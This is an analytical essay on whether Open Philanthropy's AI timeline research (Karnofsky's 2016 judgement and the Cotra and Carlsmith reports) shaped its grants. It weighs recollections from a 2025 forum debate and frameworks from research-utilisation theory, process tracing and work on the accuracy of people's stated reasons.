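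Karnofsky acknowledged that the advisers were close friends and not a representative sample of researchers, but said that all three were at the cutting edge of their field and that friendship allowed long, detailed discussions he could not have had with strangers. He didn't think he should discard what he had learned because of who had told him. This argument is reasonable but incomplete. Friends may well speak more frankly, but they also tend to share assumptions, and longer conversations would not correct for that.

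He did look for other opinions. In early 2016 he and his colleagues asked 35 AI researchers they did not know well for conversations, and spoke to 25. They made a particular effort to reach sceptics. About three-quarters of the conversations were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. The group met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, and became slightly more positive about its plans.

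The conversations did test Open Philanthropy's thinking, but only weakly on timelines. Most of these researchers had not spent much time on the risks of advanced AI, and they were asked about Open Philanthropy's plans as well as its background views. Ten of the 35 requests had not led to a conversation, and the people most likely to disagree may have been over-represented among those who did not take part. Several high-profile researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

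Karnofsky suggested that he might be in an "echo chamber", with his advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing his belief in the cause. He said this remained a concern, though he did not consider it decisive. In September he described his changing social circle as a relatively minor factor. He said he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had much stronger connections to the community, but otherwise saw little of its members socially. People are not very good at judging this sort of influence on themselves, so his own assessment should count for less than the evidence that he looked for critics.

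### Whether it was research

Karnofsky's inquiry had several features of good research. He asked a specific question, gathered different kinds of evidence, gave a probability and said what would have lowered it. Muehlhauser's two studies cited sources that anyone could follow up, though he called the one on past forecasts "incomplete and non-systematic". In the conversations, Karnofsky acted more like an investor deciding whether to back a company, consulting a few trusted experts at length and then making a judgement. Since the 10% estimate rested mostly on those conversations, it is best described as an expert judgement supported by some research.

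If Karnofsky described his own reasoning correctly, that is enough for the judgement to count as an input to the 2016 ranking. Research can affect a decision without being published, or even very good. Its quality matters more to whether Open Philanthropy was right to rely on it, and on that question Karnofsky's prediction about a more thorough investigation can be compared with his later views. In 2021, drawing on the technical reports that Open Philanthropy had since produced, he gave new estimates in *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today*, a post on his personal blog, Cold Takes. He still gave "more than a 10% chance" by 2036, with about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

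## The view that the reports came to govern funding

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that Open Philanthropy's timeline research had mattered far too much. On 20 December 2025, he posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, and on LessWrong, a related site where many readers worry about AI risk. People had been asking him in private for his criticisms of effective altruism, and he felt guilty about giving answers that nobody had a chance to refute. So he set out the belief that his criticisms relied on most and asked insiders to contradict it.

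### The charge

Yudkowsky believed that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists more generally, had been badly wrong about when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in disaster. He wrote that these beliefs "were in control of funding" and that the people who held them had publicly promoted them at the expense of saner ones.

On timelines, he cited Cotra's draft report, which gave a median of about 30 years. He recalled that leaders who disagreed with her had mostly expected AI later than she did. On the risk itself, he cited a second report, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%. He thought Carlsmith had reached this figure through a "Multiple Stage Fallacy", in which someone splits an outcome into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a number that is far too small.

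His evidence was a personal recollection. Open Philanthropy staff had told him in person that Cotra and Carlsmith were representative of the funder's view, and that a worldview like theirs would control his institute's chances of getting money. They said the institute should expect decisions "to be premised on roughly these views" and make its case accordingly. He did not name the staff or date the conversation. It must have taken place after Cotra and Carlsmith had done their work, so it is not evidence about the grants of 2016 and 2017. It also concerned only one applicant, the institute he had founded. He acknowledged that he was an outsider and had not engaged much with what he considered a lost cause.

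He said he would change his mind if someone could show that people with shorter timelines, or higher estimates of the risk, had controlled substantial amounts of funding before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He would also accept evidence that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views, but not internal debates, talks by invited dissenters or forum posts by mid-level staff. He chose ChatGPT's release as the cutoff because he thought it had made short timelines respectable.

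Yudkowsky compared public statements that AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 to an announcement by an expert in an expensive suit on a sinking ship. Just as passengers begin to listen to someone urging them into the lifeboats, the expert says the ship has a 10% chance of sinking within a week.

This exclusion removes the best-documented timeline belief in Open Philanthropy's history, which Karnofsky gave in 2016 as a reason for ranking AI highly. The exclusion makes sense for Yudkowsky's purpose of finding out whether people with the right opinions had ever held power. But funding can depend on a belief even if the belief is wrong, and a funder that acted on a 10% chance was acting on a belief about timelines.

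### Three claims in one

The statement that the reports' views controlled funding combines three claims, from weakest to strongest: that the reports described what staff already believed, that they shaped those beliefs, and that they determined which grants Open Philanthropy made. Staff might have expected AI around 2050 before Cotra wrote anything, in which case her report would have described their view without shaping it. Or her report might have changed their minds about the date without changing any grants.

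If Yudkowsky remembered the conversation correctly, it is good evidence that the reports described a common view, because the staff called the two authors representative. It is also some evidence about grants, because the staff said that decisions would rest on such views. But it is no evidence of where the views came from, because staff who had reached a similar date on their own years earlier could have given his institute the same advice.

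### Whether staff agreed with Cotra and Carlsmith

The commenter who had worked at Russell's centre, probably Rohin Shah, conceded a good deal. Shah completed his doctorate there and later joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The commenter wrote that if one had to ascribe beliefs to Open Philanthropy as an organisation around 2020, they would be a median timeline of about 30 years and roughly a 10% chance of "utter AI ruin". He said he had known somewhat more than the public did, and that this summary left out a lot of detail. His agreement carries some weight because he disagreed with Yudkowsky about nearly everything else and thought Open Philanthropy's record on timelines looked great in retrospect.

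Others remembered shorter timelines, evidently including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He wrote that many staff had put the median at less than 30 years and the risk above 10%. He had considered Carlsmith's low estimate silly at the time, and believed that most people working on AI grants had higher estimates.

On the EA Forum, William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, recalled a "Great AI Timelines Scare" in 2017. A couple of leading safety researchers had started arguing that advanced AI might be five years away, and many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, thought it was 10 to 20 years away. His "subjective impression" was that people around Open Philanthropy had generally expected advanced AI sooner than Cotra did in her report.

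These memories conflict less than they seem to. MacAskill was describing a wide circle that included advisers, who did not approve grants. Karnofsky did approve them, and in 2021 he gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2060, which put his median later than Cotra's. That fits Yudkowsky's memory that the leaders who disagreed with Cotra leaned towards longer timelines. But the gap between the two medians was small compared with Karnofsky's uncertainty. He could have sympathised with someone who said 25% or 75% by 2060, or as much as 40–50% by 2036.

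People in the debate were also not always discussing the same event. Matthew Barnett, another commenter on the EA Forum, pointed out that Cotra had forecast software that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year. Yudkowsky described her date as a median for artificial general intelligence, which many people would expect to come first. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reported that in 2017 he and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had plotted their beliefs about when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The eight median dates ran from 2024 to 2079, with the middle at 2034. Ord's figures are a good answer to Yudkowsky's charge against "Oxford EA". They are weaker evidence about Open Philanthropy, since the participants did not work there and were not forecasting Cotra's tenfold acceleration.

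Carlsmith's 5% estimate of the risk of disaster seems not to have reflected the views of Karnofsky, who was in charge. In August 2022 Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident that AI would or would not take over, meaning anyone who put the odds below 10% or above 90%. His reply to Yudkowsky suggests that he held a similar view for most of the period.

Open Philanthropy's researchers did not all agree with Cotra either. Shah noted that hers was the only one of their reports with a median of about 30 years. Davidson's report on semi-informative priors had implied much later dates, and another of his reports, on how quickly AI might advance as computing power grew, implied much earlier ones. That second report was nearly final well before ChatGPT's release but came out two months after it, too late for Yudkowsky's test. A commenter who had helped build the model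 said its basic argument had existed in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021.

Shah argued that Open Philanthropy was unlikely to have held Davidson's report back until short timelines were respectable, because a large organisation would have had to notice the change in mood, revise its strategy, find the suppressed report and polish it, all within two months. His argument is convincing, and it means some of the funder's researchers were working on a case for shorter timelines before the cutoff. However, neither commenter said the work had guided a grant, so this doesn't meet Yudkowsky's standard.

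Some people close to Open Philanthropy may also have held shorter timelines that they did not publish. One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this secret. They feared outsiders would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. One person's memory of an unrecorded talk is weak evidence, and the commenter could not name the speakers. If the recollection is accurate, though, the published reports are a poor guide to what some of the funder's advisers thought.

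All of these people were writing after several years of fast progress in AI, when it was more flattering to have expected it early, which is a reason to give more weight to admissions of long timelines than to memories of short ones. By late 2025 Karnofsky thought transformative AI more likely than not by about 2031, and he admitted that his earlier view, which put it later, might count as "bad AI timelines", depending on how foreseeable the change had been. Together with Shah's concession, this makes it likely that Cotra's median fairly described the organisation's central view, though many of its staff and advisers expected transformative AI sooner.

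### Whether the reports changed anyone's mind

Much less testimony supports the claim that the reports shaped what staff believed. Yudkowsky wrote that Open Philanthropy "was guided by Cotra's estimate and promoted that estimate", but he did not name anyone there whose timelines it had changed. Karnofsky said his view had been broadly stable for several years before November 2021.

Daniel Kokotajlo gave the clearest account of Cotra's report changing someone's mind. He was a forecaster who did not work for the funder and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. He had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet, replaced her parameters with ones he thought more accurate, and ended with a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, people did not admit that their intuition came first and they chose the parameters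 afterwards. Kokotajlo agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions, but thought that playing with the model had shifted his, as far as he could tell. His median was about 20 years earlier than the 2050 date that Yudkowsky blamed the report for spreading.

Another commenter remembered that many effective altruists had expected AI even later than Cotra did, and that her report had helped move their estimates in the right direction. Cotra noted in footnotes that advisers she respected had shorter timelines. The commenter did not remember Open Philanthropy treating the report as especially authoritative.

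Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote on the EA Forum that he had seen the reports as "earnest attempts" by staff to work out what was true and let others engage with their reasoning, though he had not agreed with all of it. He accepted that it was somewhat "confounding" for people at a big funder to do this work, but thought it mattered more that someone was doing it at all.

Yudkowsky replied that they had indeed been earnest. He thought the tragedy was that they had not recognised how hard it is to form beliefs uninfluenced by "what plays well with our funders and friends". In his view, Biological anchors was the absurd and ultimately self-serving result.

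This explanation fits poorly with his charge. If social pressure produced the belief in a date around 2050, then Cotra's report gave that belief a respectable form but did not create it, and Open Philanthropy would probably have held much the same view without her. That is close to the position that the reports confirmed what Open Philanthropy already believed. Yudkowsky also said that his long critique of the method had roughly zero effect on the funder. He took this as a sign that the organisation was broken, but staff may have read the critique and disagreed, as Shah did.

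### Whether grants followed the median

Shlegeris disputed the charge most directly. He recalled that most of the AI safety funding had been aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years and risks above 10%. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement about the chance of transformative AI within 20 years as an example, and said that a funder that assumed the technology would arrive late and pose little risk would have run a massively different AI safety programme. He gave evidence for only some of this, and none for the claim about risk.

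His argument depends on the difference between how likely someone thinks a scenario is and how much it affects what they do. Suppose a funder's median estimate is that AI will arrive in 30 years, but they see a 15% chance of it arriving within 15, and a grant made now would do ten times as much good if it came that early. The early scenarios then account for almost two-thirds of the grant's expected benefit (0.15 × 10 = 1.5, against 0.85 × 1 = 0.85), so the funder should design the grant mainly for them.

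This calculation uses the 15% chance of early arrival, not the median. If a report convinced the same funder that this chance was only 2%, the early scenarios would account for about a sixth of the benefit, and a different grant might look better. So if Shlegeris's argument is correct, Cotra's median did not necessarily determine the grants, but her estimate of the chance of early arrival might still have changed them.

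Karnofsky made a related argument from his own experience. He was generally unconvinced by attempts to judge people's decisions by how well they had predicted one quantity, because some people predict badly but decide well, and others do the reverse. He gave the example of a financial trader, who needs to know whether to buy or sell a stock and how to hedge unwanted risks, but puts much less work into a full probability distribution over its future price. He often tried to do only as much forecasting as he needed to make good decisions. He also distinguished actions that do well across many plausible scenarios from brittle ones that only make sense if a particular forecast is right.

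He wrote that, for Open Philanthropy, a 10–50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036 had felt like plenty of reason for urgent action. Between 2016 and 2022, while he oversaw its work on AI risk, he had spent significant time on what the organisation should do if it had ten, five or three years left, because he wanted to be sure that it was taking the best opportunities on each assumption.

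He also thought following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions. Many of them had wanted less effort on policy and more money for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some had seemed to treat the amount of money granted as something to maximise. He did not wish Open Philanthropy had shared this attitude more, even supposing artificial general intelligence was only a year away.

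The distinction between predictions and decisions is sound, but it doesn't settle whether the funding depended on the timelines research. A trader with no precise price forecast still needs a view on whether the stock is cheap, and Karnofsky needed a view on whether AI might come soon. He named no grant that came out of his exercise with ten, five and three years, so the exercise isn't good evidence that short timelines influenced grants. Like Shlegeris, he described a way of thinking, which an outsider can't test against the funder's records without knowing which grants to look at.

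Karnofsky was also defending his own record, and his wish to show that he took short timelines seriously is a reason for caution. His ties to the AI company Anthropic are a less direct reason. LessWrong's *Holden Karnofsky*, a short biographical page, dates his move there to January 2025, and in *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies* he disclosed that his wife is its president and co-founder. These ties give him an interest in how people judge the early funding of AI safety, but no obvious reason to exaggerate or play down the role of timelines.

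Yudkowsky did not accept Shlegeris's argument. Returning to the ship analogy, he said that preparing for an early sinking might excuse the expert only if things would have gone worse without him. He thought nothing had broken the "logjam" until ChatGPT, and that Open Philanthropy's influence had been strongly harmful afterwards. Shlegeris asked whether this meant that his claims, even if true, would not change Yudkowsky's mind. The question was fair, because Yudkowsky had asked for evidence about what controlled the money and was now judging whether the money had done good.

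But Shlegeris had not quite met the original test either. Yudkowsky wanted evidence that people who believed in shorter timelines held power, and Shlegeris mostly showed that people with a range of beliefs had planned for shorter timelines.

No one offered an example of Cotra's or Carlsmith's report deciding a grant. Shah thought such beliefs had made little difference to technical research. He said he did not know about grants for publicising short timelines or a high risk, although he remembered few good opportunities for such grants in 2020. A median forecast might have mattered more for publicity than for research. A funder can pay for research in case AI comes early while expecting it to come late, but it would be odd for that funder to pay for a campaign telling the public that AI will probably come early.

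Open Philanthropy's concern for its reputation, rather than its view of AI timelines, could explain even its treatment of Yudkowsky's own institute. One commenter had heard a rumour that academics dismissed the institute as cranks, and that Open Philanthropy feared it would lose credibility if it was seen to be close to them. The commenter added that Open Philanthropy, in its published account of one grant, gave a possible range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million and said it chose the lowest figure partly because of the signal it would send.

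### What applicants thought the funder wanted

The reports could also have affected grants even if no staff member applied them. Researchers may write proposals to suit a funder's beliefs, or those who disagree may never apply. Yudkowsky described this as a standard dynamic of "grantees telling the grantmaker what it wants to hear". He thought papers tended to do more harm than good when a funder's staff had said that AI was probably many years away and probably wouldn't kill everyone, but that they would like some papers just in case. One person replied that this was a poor model of the staff's attitudes. Asked how the harm came about, Yudkowsky suggested a mixture of selection and researchers "knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered", and said he could not estimate the share of each.

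Shah had expected this argument and gave an example against it. While he was at Russell's centre, which Open Philanthropy funded, he and his colleagues asked someone from Open Philanthropy about a belief. The person declined to answer, to keep grantees from adjusting their opinions to match the funder's. Shah found this frustrating and argued that the researchers were too opinionated to be swayed, though he conceded that some might have conformed anyway. He wrote that some communities had certainly deferred to Open Philanthropy, but he attributed this more to its staff's reputation as good thinkers than to their money, and compared it to the deference that Yudkowsky himself receives.

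The anecdote shows that at least one person at the funder took the danger seriously. It also shows how hard the danger was to avoid, since applicants could already read the researchers' published forecasts and infer a good deal about what staff might believe.

Yudkowsky's own example was about forecasters, not applicants for research grants. He said that Open Philanthropy had paid "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, for predictions, and that they had given AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He suspected that they had understood which answers were welcome. A commenter who looked up what seemed to be the relevant tournament found that the superforecasters had put the chance at 5% or more.

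A better test from the same discussion compares the superforecasters' predictions with Cotra's. In 2020 she forecast that someone would spend $1 billion on training a single AI system in 2025. In 2022 the superforecasters expected the largest such sum to be $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. If they had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, their numbers should have been much closer to hers. Jacob Steinhardt, one of Karnofsky's early advisers, had used Open Philanthropy's money to commission other forecasts, which also greatly underestimated AI progress. He added that some very good forecasters who specialised in AI had been surprised as well, which suggests the errors were honest.

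Yudkowsky replied by pointing to a contest Open Philanthropy had once run for essays challenging its views on AI, in which all the prize money went to entries arguing for longer timelines or lower risk. He inferred that it secretly wanted disagreement in that direction, and that forecasters might have sensed this. The commenter answered that one could just as easily imagine a funder that wanted forecasters to sound more extreme so that its own position would look moderate. If both agreement and disagreement with the funder show that people are adapting to it, no forecast could count against the theory. Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying he should take somewhat more seriously the possibility that the superforecasters had delivered "an honest terrible report".

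The claim remains more plausible for applicants than for forecasters, because an applicant's salary may depend on the answer. Nobody in the discussion admitted to changing a proposal to suit Open Philanthropy, but few people would admit that in public. The closest thing to direct evidence is the conversation Yudkowsky described at the start, in which Open Philanthropy staff advised his institute to address its case to Cotra's and Carlsmith's premises. If he recalled it correctly, the funder told at least one applicant which beliefs to argue from, unlike Shah's colleagues.

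## What would show that research influenced a decision

People who argued about Open Philanthropy's timeline research often meant different things by "influence". A report can determine who gets money, as Yudkowsky alleged, or it can just help people think about a problem. These two kinds of influence would leave different evidence.

### The uses of research

In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), the sociologist Carol Weiss identified seven things people could mean when they said that policymakers had used social science. In the most familiar, which later writers call instrumental use, an official facing a decision lacks some fact or estimate, a study supplies it, and the official acts on it. Suppose Open Philanthropy had planned to double its AI budget if its researchers put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 10%, and had then done so because their estimate was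 higher. That would have been an instrumental use of their research.

*Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research* (Davies and Nutley, 2015) criticised the heavy emphasis on this picture, in which one person starts with a question, looks for evidence, weighs it and applies the result. Research can also change how people see a problem, which Weiss called enlightenment. Carrie Conaway, who has worked on connecting research with policy, thinks this is probably far more common than instrumental use. The ideas spread gradually, and the people they affect often can't name the study they came from. For example, a grantmaker who had absorbed Cotra's method might start treating AI timelines as a question about computing power, and judge proposals differently. If the grantmaker never cited her, a search of grant write-ups would probably miss her influence.

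People also use research to support a position they already hold. Weiss called this political use, and she did not consider it improper unless someone distorted the findings. Good evidence for an existing policy can help undecided people. On the confirmation view, the 2020–2021 reports were an example of political use.

One report can serve all three purposes for different readers, so evidence that Cotra wanted to persuade academics doesn't show that her colleagues ignored her results.

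Another of Weiss's categories, tactical use, covers research whose findings hardly matter, such as a study that officials commission to put off a decision. Nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy was stalling in this way. But it did hold back budget growth while it looked for a better way to choose between causes, so a research programme can affect spending before it produces results.

### Why organisations gather information they don't use

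A funder might spend years on reports that change none of its decisions. Martha Feldman and James March argued in "Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol" (1981) that organisations routinely do this sort of thing. They wrote that members of organisations "act first and receive requested information later", as quoted in Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), a blog post about their paper.

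They gave several explanations. The people who collect information are often not the people who use it, and may care more about its quantity than its relevance. Decision-makers know that others will judge their choices in hindsight, so they try to anticipate more outcomes than they can take into account. People with competing aims produce information to win arguments, and their colleagues learn to distrust it. Most importantly, gathering information symbolises competent decision-making, so a thick report reassures people that the organisation chose carefully, whether or not anyone relied on it.

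This last explanation could apply to Open Philanthropy, which prided itself on careful reasoning. It had good reason to want its largest funding decisions to look well researched, even if its leaders had already made up their minds. The existence of long reports is therefore poor evidence that they influenced those decisions.

Feldman and March also described information that organisations collect to monitor their surroundings. A company may check its sales every week and act only when they fall. Similarly, timeline reports could have changed no grants because they contained no surprises. To tell this apart from symbolic research, one would need to know what the funder would have done with a surprising result.

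### Two tests for causes in a single case

Open Philanthropy made each of its decisions only once, so researchers can't measure the effect of timeline reports by comparing many funders that had them with many that didn't. Political scientists who face this problem use process tracing, which looks for causes in a single case through detailed evidence about how events unfolded. According to James Mahoney, its tests can help to establish that one event happened, that another happened later, and that the first caused the second. The dates of reports and grants can show which came first, but not whether the reports caused the grants.

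*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sorts tests of a hypothesis by whether passing them is necessary or sufficient for accepting it. A hypothesis must pass a "hoop test" to survive, but passing does not confirm it. Passing a "smoking-gun test" strongly confirms a hypothesis, while failing only weakens it somewhat. For example, someone caught holding a smoking gun is probably guilty, but many guilty people are never caught with one.

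Collier took his examples from the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, is found dead. Someone had drugged the stable boy by hiding opium in his curried mutton, and only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for curry that night. This is a smoking gun for the hypothesis that the plot began in the household, and a failed hoop test for the hypothesis that an outsider named Simpson killed Straker.

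If Cotra's report influenced a grant, someone with a say in the grant must have known about her findings, at least in draft, before making the decision. The grants of 2016 and 2017 fail this hoop test, while most from late 2020 onwards could pass it. A smoking gun would be a memo, written before the grant, that used her forecast to set the amount.

The strength of a clue can depend on what the investigator already knows. Straker, the dead trainer, had a surgical knife with him. Collier wrote that the knife confirmed Straker meant to harm the horse if such a knife was extremely unusual, but that it might have been a coincidence if the knife was only somewhat unusual. The same applies to Yudkowsky's memory of staff telling his institute to argue from Cotra's and Carlsmith's premises. The conversation is strong evidence that those premises mattered to Open Philanthropy's decisions if staff hardly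 ever gave applicants such advice, but much weaker evidence if they routinely suggested that applicants address whatever the funder had published.

In a 2019 addendum, Collier endorsed the political scientist Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations need not exclude one another. Eliminating alternatives, which is largely how Holmes identified the killer, is therefore less useful here. A judgement about AI timelines could have raised AI's ranking in 2016, and the later reports could have both confirmed that ranking and affected how much Open Philanthropy spent in 2021. Evidence against one of these claims is not automatically evidence for another.

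### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Much of the evidence about Open Philanthropy consists of reasons that Karnofsky and his colleagues gave for their own decisions. Even honest people can be wrong about why they made a decision. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

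Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their choices by working out a plausible cause, not by observing the actual one. In another experiment, students read about a job applicant, rated her, and said how much each of several facts had affected their ratings. Other people, who had seen only a short description of each fact, guessed what its effect would be. The two groups gave very similar answers. Both were accurate about ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows that good grades should count, but poor at explaining how much people liked the applicant.

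If this is right, a grantmaker might sincerely say they funded AI safety because they thought AI might arrive soon, whether or not that belief affected the decision, since it is an excellent reason to fund such work. Nisbett and Wilson did find that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists had some idea of what influenced their professional judgements, but thought these people might just be remembering rules they had learned. Open Philanthropy also had explicit criteria for choosing causes, and its staff could have described those criteria accurately without knowing how far they had followed them.

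Later critics thought the experiments showed much less. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), pointed out that the shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. Because the stockings were identical, shoppers following this rule would choose the last pair, and they would be correct to say that they had judged quality. Similarly, if someone views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, the day is not their reason for choosing it. A philosopher's commentary published with Newell and Shanks added that the shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. People might report their reasons much more accurately when they have real ones.

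There is now good evidence that people can report how much weight they gave to each factor in a choice. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson, Kober and colleagues (2025) had people choose between homes to rent and then say how much weight they had given to each feature. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, while a sample of decision scientists had predicted 0.44. Observers who saw the same choices did worse, even though they earned a bonus for accuracy.

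These participants had two advantages over a funder choosing a cause. They knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, and they made a series of similar choices in a controlled setting. Even so, individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and people's ratings of their self-insight did not predict it.

Newell and Shanks distinguish between the belief behind a decision and the source of that belief. Someone may order spinach because they believe it is healthy, and believe this because their mother said so when they were a child. They can be right about why they ordered it but have forgotten where the belief came from. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. Karnofsky could have been right that his timeline judgement raised AI's ranking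 and still have misjudged how much of that judgement came from evidence and how much from trusting his friends. Showing that the funding depended on his judgement therefore wouldn't show that the judgement depended on research.

Influence is also harder to show in an organisation, because the person who explains a decision may not be the only one who made it. Grants in 2016 needed approval from both Karnofsky and Cari Tuna, and the published reasoning was mostly Karnofsky's.

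A statement deserves more weight if someone recorded it at the time, before knowing how things would turn out, because forgetting and hindsight are less likely to distort it. Newell and Shanks likewise recommended asking people as soon as possible after they act. Specific statements also deserve more weight because others can check them. For example, "without this forecast we would have spent half as much" is compatible with fewer budgets than "timelines mattered".

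A statement is also more credible if it could hurt the speaker's reputation, because people have a motive to make flattering claims about themselves, true or not. Karnofsky's 2016 account of how AI would have ranked without his timeline judgement was prompt and fairly specific, and it exposed him to the criticism that a major priority rested on private conversations. The recollections from 2025 were not prompt, and most of them did not put the speaker's reputation at risk.

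### What each position predicts

The three positions lead to different expectations about the evidence, although some of the differences are small.

| Evidence | If the reports confirmed an earlier decision | If a timeline judgement was an input from the start | If the reports came to govern funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | AI becomes a priority before the reports exist | An inquiry into timelines comes before AI's high ranking | Decision-makers know the findings before the grants in question |
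| Counterfactual stated at the time | Staff would keep the same plans whatever the reports found | Leaders would have ranked AI lower without the judgement | Staff name findings that would raise or cut spending |
| Recollection years later | Staff remember the reports as explaining what they already thought | Staff remember the chance of early AI shaping the first plans | Staff or applicants remember forecasts deciding proposals |
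| Budget change after a report | Spending follows earlier plans | Spending follows the leaders' own judgement, whenever that changes | Spending departs from earlier plans in the direction of the findings |
| Grant refused because of a forecast | No refusal rests on the reports | A refusal could rest on the 2016 judgement | Some refusals rest on the reports |

A budget increase after a report is weaker evidence of influence than it may seem. It is consistent with all three positions, since the funder's total giving may be growing anyway. A departure from an earlier spending plan would be stronger evidence, especially if the funder's spending on other causes had not changed in the same way.

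A grant refused because of a forecast would be much stronger evidence. One way to measure its strength is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if another is true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator gives a 25% chance that funding depended on the reports and a 75% chance that the reports only confirmed funding decisions. She looks for a documented refusal based on the reports. If funding depended on them, she has a 10% chance of finding one, because funders rarely publish their refusals. If they only confirmed decisions, she has a 0.5% chance of finding a document that wrongly suggests funding depended on them.

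In this smoking-gun test, the likelihood ratio for finding such a document is 0.10 / 0.005 = 20. Finding one would change her odds from 1:3 to 20:3, raising the probability that the reports governed funding from 25% to about 87%. If she finds nothing, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.995, or about 0.90, and the probability falls only to about 23%.

Better access would make an empty search more informative. With full access to the files, she might have had a 50% chance of finding a real refusal, and finding nothing would then reduce the probability to about 14%. Few people in the 2025 debate had access to the files, so their failure to name such a grant is closer to the first case.

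She could multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces were independent. Karnofsky made his two statements about how he would have ranked AI at about the same time, so the second adds little to the first. The 2025 commenters could read one another's replies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people interviewed separately.

### When a decision has several sufficient reasons

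Asking what a funder would have done without a piece of research can give a misleading answer. Suppose a funder will enter a field if a conference of experts, the advice of a trusted scientist, or a study by its own staff convinces it that a risk is serious, and all three do. Without the study, the funder would have entered the field anyway, and the same is true of the conference and the advice. The decision therefore didn't depend on any single one of them, although the funder would have stayed out if it had had none of the three.

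Concluding that nothing influenced the funder would be odd, because its staff read the study, found it persuasive and used it in their discussions. If a fourth source, a report, had arrived by post and nobody had opened it, removing it would also have made no difference. The counterfactual question therefore can't distinguish the study from the unopened report, but evidence about what people read and discussed can.

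How much a funder spends on a field may depend on a reason even if its decision to enter the field does not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the funder would spend $4 million a year if one source convinced it, $7 million if two did, and $9 million if all three did. If all three convince it, its entry into the field depends on no single source, but without any one of them it would spend $2 million less a year. Karnofsky makes the same kind of distinction between choosing AI as a focus area and ranking it highly.

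Research can also change minds that later evidence would have changed anyway. GPT-3 had already persuaded some of Cotra's sceptical readers, and further progress in AI might have persuaded some of her colleagues even if she had written nothing. In that case, her report could have changed their minds in 2020 without affecting what they believed by 2023.

A funder might also make the same decision without a study but a different one if the study had found the opposite. If the imaginary funder's staff had found that the danger could not arise for 200 years, the funder might have stopped trusting the conference and the scientist as well, and stayed out of a field it would have entered without the study. So research can be an input to a decision that would have been the same without it, provided that the funder did not know the result in advance and would have acted on a different one.

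## What the early grants rested on

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for general support. Karnofsky and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with the proposal that became this grant. Open Philanthropy published its reasons at some length because the grant was large and unusual.

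### The reasons for funding OpenAI

Open Philanthropy thought general support would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership. It wanted to be closely involved with an organisation outside universities and government that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best.

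| Published reason | Decision it supports | Belief about timelines it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance | Making the grant | OpenAI's choices will matter while Open Philanthropy has influence there |
| More legitimacy and better careers for safety researchers | Making the grant | Only a rough one |
| Better knowledge of AI research and closer ties to top researchers | Making the grant | Only a rough one |
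| Shared values, different starting assumptions and offices in the same city | Choosing OpenAI | None |
| An outstanding cause, worth a large sum for a small chance of very large impact | Size | Indirect, since timelines had helped to raise the cause's rank |
| The importance of the cause, and of OpenAI, if transformative AI comes within 20 years | Size | A real chance of arrival by about 2037 |
| The difficulty of planning more than ten years ahead | Size | None |
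| OpenAI's importance to the whole field of AI | Size | Only a rough one |
| OpenAI's other sources of revenue | Size | None |

The size of the OpenAI grant needed explaining because OpenAI would get about nine times as much a year as Russell's centre at Berkeley, and 20 times what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had received in 2016. Open Philanthropy said it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate all its thinking on this, so its published list of reasons is incomplete.

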